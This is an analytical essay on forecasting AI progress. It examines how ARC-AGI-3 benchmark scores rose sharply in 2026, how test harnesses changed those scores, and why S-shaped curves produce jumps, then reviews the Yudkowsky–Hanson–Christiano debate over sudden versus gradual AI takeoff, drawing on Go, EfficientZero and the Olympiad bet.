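Scores kept rising in the autumn. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in early November, and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These scores may not be comparable with those in the table, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from two test set-ups.

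Other new models stayed near the bottom. ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous test, consists of visual puzzles without any interaction, and it makes a useful comparison:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 88.3% | 30.16% |
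| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |

Inkling 2 Small and Gemini 4 Argon, released within a month of each other, are ten points apart on the puzzles and 95 points apart on the games. A small lead on one test can therefore accompany a much larger lead on another. Some of the gap may come from the set-up.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. It tested the same model on the same games but used a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that feeds a model the game, keeps its notes and passes on its moves.

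With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI said in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long record instead of cutting it off.

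ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More test-time compute raised scores considerably in the Standard harness, apart from occasional drops at low effort, but made almost no difference in the adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. It still cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt.

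Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI tested it with retained reasoning and summaries. That quadrupled its odds (the score divided by its difference from 100%). If the odds also quadrupled on the 55 hidden games, Sol would have scored roughly 25% instead of 7.8%. Astra was still far better, but the harness accounts for part of the apparent gap.

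Either harness can be defended. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all developers' models alike, and because it thinks a truly general system should cope without special help. OpenAI argues that people use its models with memory switched on, so a test without memory doesn't measure what customers use. According to The Decoder, the two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that put the company's models at a disadvantage. For measuring a trend over time, using the same harness throughout matters more than which one is used.

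People can also build a harness for particular games, and then the score partly measures their ingenuity. Before the release, a team at Duke University wrote one that let a model run its own code to search its past moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize took the first result as proof that models could perceive the grid well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception, not planning, decides the scores. Astra's results suggest that memory was at least as important as perception for that model, since the adapter added 36 points without changing how the grid looked.

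### Pokémon and other long games

Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but it also finished commercial video games. OpenAI wrote in its July article that Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a long role-playing game, using only the picture on the screen. It had also beaten the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer, and solved the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed it winning a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

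These wins are hard to turn into a trend. Finishing a game is a yes-or-no result, and the streams used different harnesses. A Pokémon player loses nothing by wandering for hours, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 a model that takes five times as many moves as a human gets almost no credit. Language models also have an advantage in old games because people have written a great deal about how to win them. That can't explain the result in the daily challenge, which was randomised, though Slay the Spire 2 does resemble its predecessor.

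Matches between models would give a better record, since an Elo rating keeps rising as long as one player can beat another. The language models that play chess by imitation, which CHSM8 played against, can be rated this way. But their developers trained them for chess, so their ratings are little evidence of how well models without such training would play.

### How steady ability can produce a steep score

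Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. Researchers who build such an index assume that each test score rises along an S-shaped curve as a single underlying ability increases. They then estimate the model abilities and test difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. Epoch's index grew by about 14 to 15 points a year, or about seven points every half year, while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply.

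The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic one, the same shape as the win rate under Elo:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50%), and k sets how steep the curve is. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by e^k.

Suppose that the seven points took the best score from 0.50% to 62.7%. The odds rose from 0.005 to 1.68, or about 335-fold, so each index point must have multiplied them by 2.3. That gives the following scores:

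| Index points since March | Score |
|---|---|
| −7 | 0.0015% |
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 8 | 79% |
| 10 | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every step from March, but the first point of ability adds 0.6 percentage points to the score and the seventh adds 20.

This curve is drawn through the March and September scores, so only the scores between them can test it. On 24 July, 41 days before Astra's result, the index would have been about 1.6 points lower, which gives a score of 31%, close to the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored. For the beginning of June the curve gives about 8%, but Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% that month. The real rise therefore started later and was steeper than the curve shows.

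Several features of ARC-AGI-3 probably make its scores rise steeply as models improve. Models tend to either misunderstand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. Because of this "binary-like pattern", as ARC Prize calls it, a game's score can jump from near zero to near the maximum. The designers also kept only games within a fairly narrow range of human difficulty. If the games are about equally hard for models too, a model that becomes able to solve one will soon solve most of them. Finally, the scoring squares efficiency and gives the first levels little weight, which keeps scores low for models that have only begun to make progress.

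A smooth index can hide a jump in one skill, because it averages over many. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", and its president, Greg Kamradt, spoke of a "meaningful step change" in OpenAI's announcement. They had watched the model play, and their description of its notes partly supports them. Astra invented a compact code for the objects, rules and planned moves in each game, and wrote it more precisely than earlier models had. But The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra six weeks earlier, so this skill seems to have developed over more than one model.

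### Are sudden gains an artefact of the measure?

Researchers had argued over such jumps for years, because larger language models sometimes seemed to gain an ability all at once. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often came from how researchers measured performance. Many tests count an answer as right only if every part of it is right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, and the parts are independent, it gets all T parts right with probability p^T, which stays near zero for a long time even while p rises steadily.

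Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks with many steps. If a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Each row of the next table halves the error rate and also gives the chance of finishing a 500-step task.

| Errors per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
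| 1% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 8% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 29% |
| 0.125% | 554 | 53% |
| 0.0625% | 1,109 | 73% |

All three columns show the same progress. The task length doubles in every row and can keep doubling indefinitely. The chance of success starts near zero, jumps by about 20 to 25 percentage points per row in the middle, and then levels off towards 100%.

Later work has mostly supported the idea of an underlying smooth scale. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted S-shaped curves relating compute to scores on two large collections of language tasks. They also cite Ruan and colleagues (2024), who found that the main factor shared by many tests correlates with the logarithm of compute, and Ho and colleagues (2025), who found the same correlation for an ability index like Epoch's.

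One objection is that the measure that jumps is often the one people care about. Someone who wants a program to finish a 500-step job gains nothing from a model that fails at step 60 instead of step 30. For that person, the jump in the middle of the table is real, even though the error rate fell evenly.

After the event, some transformation will also turn almost any rise into a straight line. The explanation is therefore convincing only if somebody can measure the underlying quantity separately and show that it improved while the score was flat. That isn't always possible, as the Craftax players' late discovery of the dungeon showed.

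The smooth scale also leaves open what moved the models along it. Fogelson and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of training compute C on a test whose answers have T parts:

accuracy = e^(−LT), where L = A × C^(−α).

L is the model's average error in predicting text, above the minimum that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants. Under a standard scaling law for language models, halving L takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 0.50% to 62.7% means reducing L × T from 5.3 to 0.47, which is three and a half halvings and requires about seven million times as much compute.

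No developer increased its training compute by anything like that in half a year. The formula describes answers to questions, not moves in a game, so seven million is only a rough indication. Even so, larger training runs alone are a poor explanation of the rise. Better methods must account for most of it, perhaps including new ways of training models to reason and to keep track of long tasks. ARC Prize's account of its first test, ARC-AGI-1, supports this conclusion. Ordinary language models still do badly on the test after years of growth, and scores rose only when developers taught models to reason before answering.

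### Scores with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues found that whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones depends on how performance is measured. They compare a leading developer that invests heavily with one on a fixed budget. Compute grows exponentially for both, but more slowly for the second, which relies only on improvements in hardware and methods. If the score has a maximum, the gap between the two must eventually shrink to zero, because both approach the same limit. If the score has no maximum, the gap can last or grow. Under some mild conditions on the curve relating score to compute, the gap then closes only if the score rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

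They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so her measure can't go above 100%, and she will eventually notice little difference between models. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs, so a more expensive model will always be worth something to him. In chess, cheap smartphones can now beat the world champion. A stronger engine still beats the phone, but someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from it.

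On a bounded score, the gap between two improving models usually widens before it closes. In March, the best and worst of the four models tested at the release of ARC-AGI-3 were 0.4 points apart. In July, Opus 5 led Sol by 22 points. By November, the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within 2.3 points of each other, too close for the test to rank the three companies reliably. Someone who looked only at the July scores might have concluded that Anthropic had pulled far ahead. The smaller models' scores had not yet started to rise by November, and most were still below 6%.

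### What a forecaster could have known in March

The logistic curve explains the steep rise only once the rise has happened. To date it in advance, a forecaster needs to know where the test lies on the scale of ability and how steep its curve is. In March 2026 she had one score near zero. If she trusted it and expected 14 index points a year, her forecast still depended on the steepness:

| Odds multiplied per index point | Points needed for a score of 50% | Date |
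|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 6.4 | About September 2026 |
| 1.5 | 13 | Early 2027 |
| 1.2 | 29 | Spring 2028 |

She could not tell from the March scores which row was right. The next two models would have made it harder, since both scored below 0.50%. She was like someone watching Hex players below their compute threshold, but she had no small boards on which to measure the slope.

ARC Prize recorded some expectations, but without dates or scores. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that success would require new abilities, including exploration, planning and memory. The March paper described machines able to adapt efficiently enough for major innovation as still "well outside our reach". In September, ARC Prize recalled a more specific hypothesis from before the launch, that models would still need many more moves than people even in games they could solve. Astra disproved it within six months.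 In the adapter harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

In its March paper, ARC Prize also predicted that developers would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. This prediction held up well. Two such ideas, retaining reasoning and summarising long records, raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

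The harness experiments before the launch were probably the best clue. The Duke team and Symbolica AI both got existing models to solve all three public preview games, and Duke's needed about as many moves as people did. Both teams had designed their software around those games, so ARC Prize was right not to count the results as general ability. But the results also showed that the models could already reason well enough for some of the games if they had help remembering. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to take the steeper curves in the table seriously.

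*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field published the same month, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a different preview result. A small network trained by reward had won a contest in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. The survey interpreted the gap between this score and human play as a sign that AI systems can't learn on their own. That was a fair description of the programs at the time, but it gave no reason to expect the gap to last.

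The history of the earlier tests would also have helped. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% from 2019 until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and about a year later ddxgz called it almost saturated. Entrants in ARC Prize's public contest, who work under strict limits on computing power, took slightly longer. The best entrant scored 24% in 2025. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the best score in the December 2026 results was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark, which nobody had reached before.

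Such tests keep producing steep rises because ARC Prize designs each one to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so current models score close to zero at first. The curve therefore starts flat by design, and the flat part is little help in predicting how long it will last. The third test lasted less than six months with the Provider Adapter harness, whereas a forecast based on the lifetimes of the first two would have been about a year.

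## Do games show whether AI in general will advance in jumps?

The dispute over whether game-playing programs show how AI as a whole will advance began before AlphaGo. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one small project could build an AI that improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. They called this "foom". Hanson expected many firms to develop AI gradually. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual progress, though he puts the probability of a sudden takeoff at about one third.

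Christiano turned his view into a forecast about the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary growth until a very powerful AI suddenly ends it. Nobody can check either forecast until very late, so both men argue from past cases, including Go, which they have returned to repeatedly.

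### What Yudkowsky infers from AlphaGo

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero favoured his side over Hanson's. Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far beyond human strength in about two years without any AI redesigning itself, which had been his main explanation in 2008 for why progress would be fast. DeepMind had also made the program stronger while discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected the need for accumulated knowledge and specialised components to stop any single laboratory from pulling far ahead.

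In 2021 he also argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though it added few new ideas to the technology it was built on. A system with 95% of the ideas behind a later one may therefore have less than 10% of its effect.

The point about new ideas holds up fairly well. Researchers had published networks that predicted Go moves, and Monte Carlo tree search was eight years old by then. But these forerunners had visible effects, since networks without search gained about seven ranks in a year, before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. DeepMind's lead also depended partly on chips that other laboratories couldn't get, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Other programmers later used the same kind of network to build strong engines such as Leela Chess Zero.

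Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it. He concluded that reality was even more extreme than his position. One could equally conclude that his theory allows jumps without predicting where they will happen. Christiano complained about this in 2021, when Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo but had trouble naming future events they disagreed about.

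Yudkowsky also distrusts smooth curves, because after any event somebody can usually find a measure that rose steadily. Astral Codex Ten quotes a related point about Go from the writer Gwern. Progress with Monte Carlo tree search had stalled, and in 2021 programs that used only this method still couldn't match human champions. Each method follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out, and the long-run trend continues only if another method arrives in time. Extrapolating the old rate of one stone a year gave a reasonable date for AlphaGo's win, but only because somebody found a new method.

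Gwern applied the same argument to language models. Successive models got steadily better at predicting text, but researchers couldn't tell from the curve at what value a model would become useful. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast the things people care about directly, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. Critics can at least check such forecasts, and if these things also change gradually, it matters less that researchers can't translate the technical measure into abilities.

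### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson responded to AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software* (Overcoming Bias, 2016). He granted that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve one product a great deal, but argued that most gains in software come from many small improvements. He compared a Go program to a single product. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software about as competent as people at nearly all the mental work an economy needs, would have a range of abilities more like a whole nation's, and he argued that nations grow more steadily than their individual firms.

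The argument that averaging smooths out jumps depends on how much different skills have in common. Suppose an economy depends on 100 skills, and each has a 5% chance of a jump in any year. If the skills are unrelated, usually between three and seven of them jump each year, and the average rises quite evenly. If one method improves them all, they may jump together, and then the average jumps too.

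In 2017 Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool, like sorting or linear regression, that beats people at particular tasks. He thought broad systems would need complicated combinations of such tools. One of his readers said that evidence against this view would be AI systems becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Some years later, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed much the same thing as AlphaGo Zero. Both GPT models combined a simple standard design with a lot of computing power and outperformed many specialised algorithms.

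Hanson therefore seems to have overestimated how many separately built parts a broad system needs. His claim that progress would be steady has held up better. Although one design now serves many skills, those skills haven't all jumped at once so far. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models on ARC Prize's games in September 2026, but Epoch's index continued to rise at roughly its usual rate.

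According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also relies on studies of innovation, which find mostly small advances, and on citation data, which show that citations aren't concentrated in a few papers in any academic field. Citations are a weak measure here because they count how often researchers mention a paper, not how much it improves a program.

Hanson also challenged his critics to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI improve in larger steps. A reader responded with David Wu's breakdown of his program's gains in Arimaa. The breakdown fits Hanson's account, since no listed change made up more than a fifth of the final year's gain. But the small gains came close enough together to produce a jump, so progress made in small steps isn't always smooth.

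According to *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson still thought in 2023 that three things are each quite rare: very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies kept secret within one project. A reader objected that the first two probably go together. If each occurs in one case in ten, all three coincide in one case in a thousand if they are independent, but in one in a hundred if the first two always occur together.

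### Does heavy investment remove jumps?

Christiano accepts that AlphaGo was a large jump, and his best guess put it about ten years ahead of trend. He attributes the jump to how little earlier work there was on Go. He expects few giant leaps on a problem when many people are already making steady progress on it, and a problem worth a lot of money usually attracts many people. AI that transforms the economy would be worth more than almost anything, so he expects it to come from a crowded field. Even language modelling was a small field in 2021, by his guess 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

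Progress should be smoother in a crowded field because more people produce more improvements. If a field averages four independent improvements of similar size a year, the number typically varies from year to year by about half the average. If it averages 400, the number varies by about 5%. But a single idea that adds as much as 400 ordinary ones would double that year's progress. Investment therefore smooths progress much better when it comes from many small, similar gains than when it includes a few enormous ones.

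AI Impacts has another argument for smooth progress, based on value for money. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then pay up to nearly a hundred times more to build such a gun. The speed of bullets may jump, but what a buyer gets per dollar hardly changes. Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern, because explosive power per unit of weight rose abruptly but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. On this account, investment makes a jump more expensive, but technical performance still jumps.

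A field's first large investment can also cause a jump. DeepMind brought a large team and a lot of hardware to Go, and IBM's custom machine beat Kasparov nine years before ordinary computers overtook the best human rating. Such jumps are harder to repeat once spending is high. A company can raise a budget from $1 million to $100 million, but nobody can easily raise one from $100 billion to $10 trillion. Christiano's argument therefore works best for fields that have been heavily funded for some time, since a field that has just attracted its first rich backer may well be about to jump.

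Yudkowsky doubted that investors find the best opportunities, even very lucrative ones. He pointed out that small software companies often beat large ones between 1980 and 2000, and that financial markets react late to news despite enormous numbers of traders. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, most making tiny improvements to existing techniques. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that companies might compete over a shallow, profitable kind of AI while the decisive advance would come from another kind that earned little until it was complete.

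Christiano agreed that he was assuming the decisive line of research would be mainstream. He said it would count against his view if an important application came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field.

The general-purpose models of 2026 offer a partial test, because companies were spending far more on them than anyone had spent on Go. The best score on ARC Prize's games still rose very steeply that summer. The scoring scale explains part of the rise, but heavy investment hadn't made the score predictable. It does seem to have shortened the leader's time ahead. Within about two months of Astra's result, the best models from three companies had nearly equal scores, though they may not have been tested under the same conditions.

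### EfficientZero and the measurement of a leap

In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view. Researchers had published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns for itself how a game works, had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that if EfficientZero really was a huge improvement, it directly falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time.

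The ratio of 2,000 was only an upper limit, since MuZero had also reached higher scores. In its own headline comparison, EfficientZero scored about 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best after the same 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky rightly objected that a ratio of scores doesn't measure how far ahead a program is, and he wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to catch up. Gwern estimated from a published graph that MuZero would need about four times as many.

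Christiano guessed that data efficiency had improved fourfold two years earlier, then twofold, and now fourfold again. The first two gains average about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the possible sizes of the new gain convert to years as follows:

| Gain in data efficiency in one year | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 1.2 |
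| 2,000 times | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Gwern estimated that EfficientZero was only a few months ahead, and even the upper limit falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The true figure remained uncertain. EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team hadn't measured it systematically, and Christiano suspected it was more than fourfold.

Other facts supported Christiano's view. A small academic group had published a program that was better than MuZero at learning from so few frames. DeepMind released similar work almost immediately afterwards, so outsiders had not clearly taken the lead. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary software progress and conceded the point to Christiano.

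He added that one such point counts for little, because jumps are rare even in a world that has them. For illustration, suppose Christiano gives a jump a 0.1% chance in any week and Yudkowsky gives it 1%. Each week without a jump then shifts the odds between their theories by about 0.9% in Christiano's favour, while a jump shifts them tenfold towards Yudkowsky. It takes 254 weeks without a jump, or nearly five years, to cancel the effect of one jump. If Yudkowsky's rate is right, jumps come about every two years, so the evidence will favour him in the long run.

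This scoring works only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a jump. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an improvement that looked like only 20% allowed another method to work for the first time. Benchmark results would be unremarkable before the new method took off, so many ordinary results would count only weakly against his view.

### The Olympiad bet

The two men eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the students' time limits. Christiano recorded the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

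The ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities determines how strong the evidence from such a bet is. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. For an observer who had trusted both equally, the odds would move to 2 to 1 in favour of Yudkowsky. If there had been no gold medal, the odds would have moved much less, to 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

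Christiano said in advance that an Olympiad gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He also said that a win would be weak evidence about trends or about progress in crowded fields, because Olympiad results showed almost no trend to extrapolate and companies had invested little in proving theorems. These positions are somewhat hard to reconcile, since the result would have made him much more confident of a hard takeoff even though it barely tested his main reason for doubting one.

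DeepMind came close in 2024. Its specialised systems solved four of the six problems, earning a silver-medal score, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental general-purpose model had reached gold. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google announced a gold too. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) notes that both models solved the first five problems, scoring 35 out of 42. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

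He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which was usually the sixth under his rule. Both models failed to solve it, so this part of his forecast held up.

Neither man's forecast compares well with other people's. On the prediction market Manifold, one early trader bet the probability of a gold medal down from 58% to 40% and considered this a good bet. A forecast of 40% would have earned five times as much credit as Christiano's and two and a half times as much as Yudkowsky's. The market may have had few traders at that stage, but one of Christiano's readers also believed that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%.

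Christiano commented on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* before the 2025 contest. He had first thought a gold medal in 2025 was completely out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He had once attended the Olympiad, and he thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks they know well. Public progress by AI in mathematics had since been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when the required score was low, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

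How surprising the gold was depends on when the forecast was made. It came earlier than forecasts from 2021 suggested. But by the spring of 2025, the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems in a similar American contest, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In May, Google announced that a model had solved a medium-hard problem from that contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* therefore argues that the medal revealed little that careful observers didn't already know. Yet before the contest, when most of this evidence was public, traders on Manifold put the chance of a gold at only 45%. Wei recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at OpenAI he thought a gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

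The result is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that progress is hard to predict than for his claim that one project will pull ahead, because two companies reached the same score in the same week.

### How often do other technologies jump?

Both men also compared AI with older inventions. Yudkowsky often cites nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and Bitcoin, none of which had a slightly worse predecessor with a tenth of the effect. Christiano prefers to cite computers, ships, chess engines and the world economy, all of which improved gradually. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another comparison.

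AI Impacts searched for advances equal to more than about ten years of progress on measures that people naturally care about, rather than trading individual examples. Its early count included around five verified cases and several other likely ones. The documented cases involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and only nuclear weapons seemed arguably very important. From this count, AI Impacts concluded that the base rate of such jumps was extremely low and that it had seen no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it called the question open. Its larger investigation later listed ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 smaller or less robust ones.

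Calculating a base rate for jumps requires the number of measures examined as well as the number of jumps found. Five jumps would be few among 10,000 measures but a lot among 20. People who search specifically for jumps will also find more of them than they would in a random sample of technologies.

How often jumps appear also depends on how broad the measure is. AI Impacts expects the miles per dollar of one brand of scooter to jump more often than those of scooters in general, and those of scooters to jump more often than those of all transport. By the same reasoning, strength at Go should jump more often than strength at board games, and both should jump more often than ability at mental work as a whole. AI Impacts also leaves out measures that nobody is trying to improve. This is sensible for studying technology, but it excludes some of the neglected fields where Christiano expects jumps,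 so jumps look rarer than they would across all measures.

AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps in AI if recent progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already worked on. AlphaGo arguably meets this condition, but only if two years of successive versions count as a single advance. Small teams had worked on Go for decades, and Christiano's estimate puts the final system at the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

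Yudkowsky argues most forcefully from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so large improvements were available once selection began to favour it. Go was in a similar position before DeepMind, because few people had worked hard on it. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their products useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees lacked a general ability, and that researchers may stumble on such an ability just as evolution did.

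### What games have that other work lacks

Game rules are exact, so a program can calculate the result of any move and search many moves ahead. This makes jumps more likely in games, because better search or a faster machine immediately improves play. A program that isn't given the rules must first learn to predict what will happen. EfficientZero's improvement came largely from learning to do this better. Training compared its predictions with the frames that followed, which gave it much more to learn from than the score alone.

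Simulated games also provide unlimited data to anyone who can pay for the computation. DeepMind could use thousands of chips to generate more games than people could play in many lifetimes. This too favours jumps, because a rich newcomer can buy years of experience at once, whereas a medical researcher has to wait for patients to recover. Yudkowsky conceded in 2017 that Go has this advantage, but asked sceptics to state openly their assumption that AI can't quickly learn what took people centuries to discover in other fields. Language models have since weakened that assumption by learning a great deal from existing text, though text doesn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has done.

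The rules of a game also determine the winner, so a program can learn from every game without a human judge. Fast progress is therefore more likely in games and in similar work, such as writing programs that must pass tests or proofs that a computer can check. It is less likely where people need months to agree on whether a plan was good. The Olympiad lies between these cases because its problems have definite answers, but people must grade proofs written in words.

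A single rating scale combines every small gain, so a good year stands out, but it doesn't by itself make a program improve faster. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI gets better at them at different times, which makes a jump in its average ability less likely.

Even so, AI's usefulness may jump more often outside games. A Go program that plays badly in 1% of positions is still a strong opponent, but Yudkowsky thinks a self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations is worth almost nothing on ordinary roads. AI Impacts replies that people usually fill such gaps, as drivers did when they used computers for navigation long before cars could steer themselves. It admits that this doesn't always work, because a person who is driving can't make use of a computer's quick reactions.

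Unlike a better Go program, a better general AI might help design its successor. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and so expects research to speed up gradually. Yudkowsky compares AI improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission causes an average of k further fissions. If k stays below 1, one fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting itself. That is 10 fissions at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and above 1 the total has no limit.

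The formula partly supports each of them. Output grows a hundredfold before the threshold, which would be noticeable, but it does so as k rises only from 0.9 to 0.999. The warning could last years or days, depending on how fast k rises, and records of Go or chess strength contain no information about that speed.
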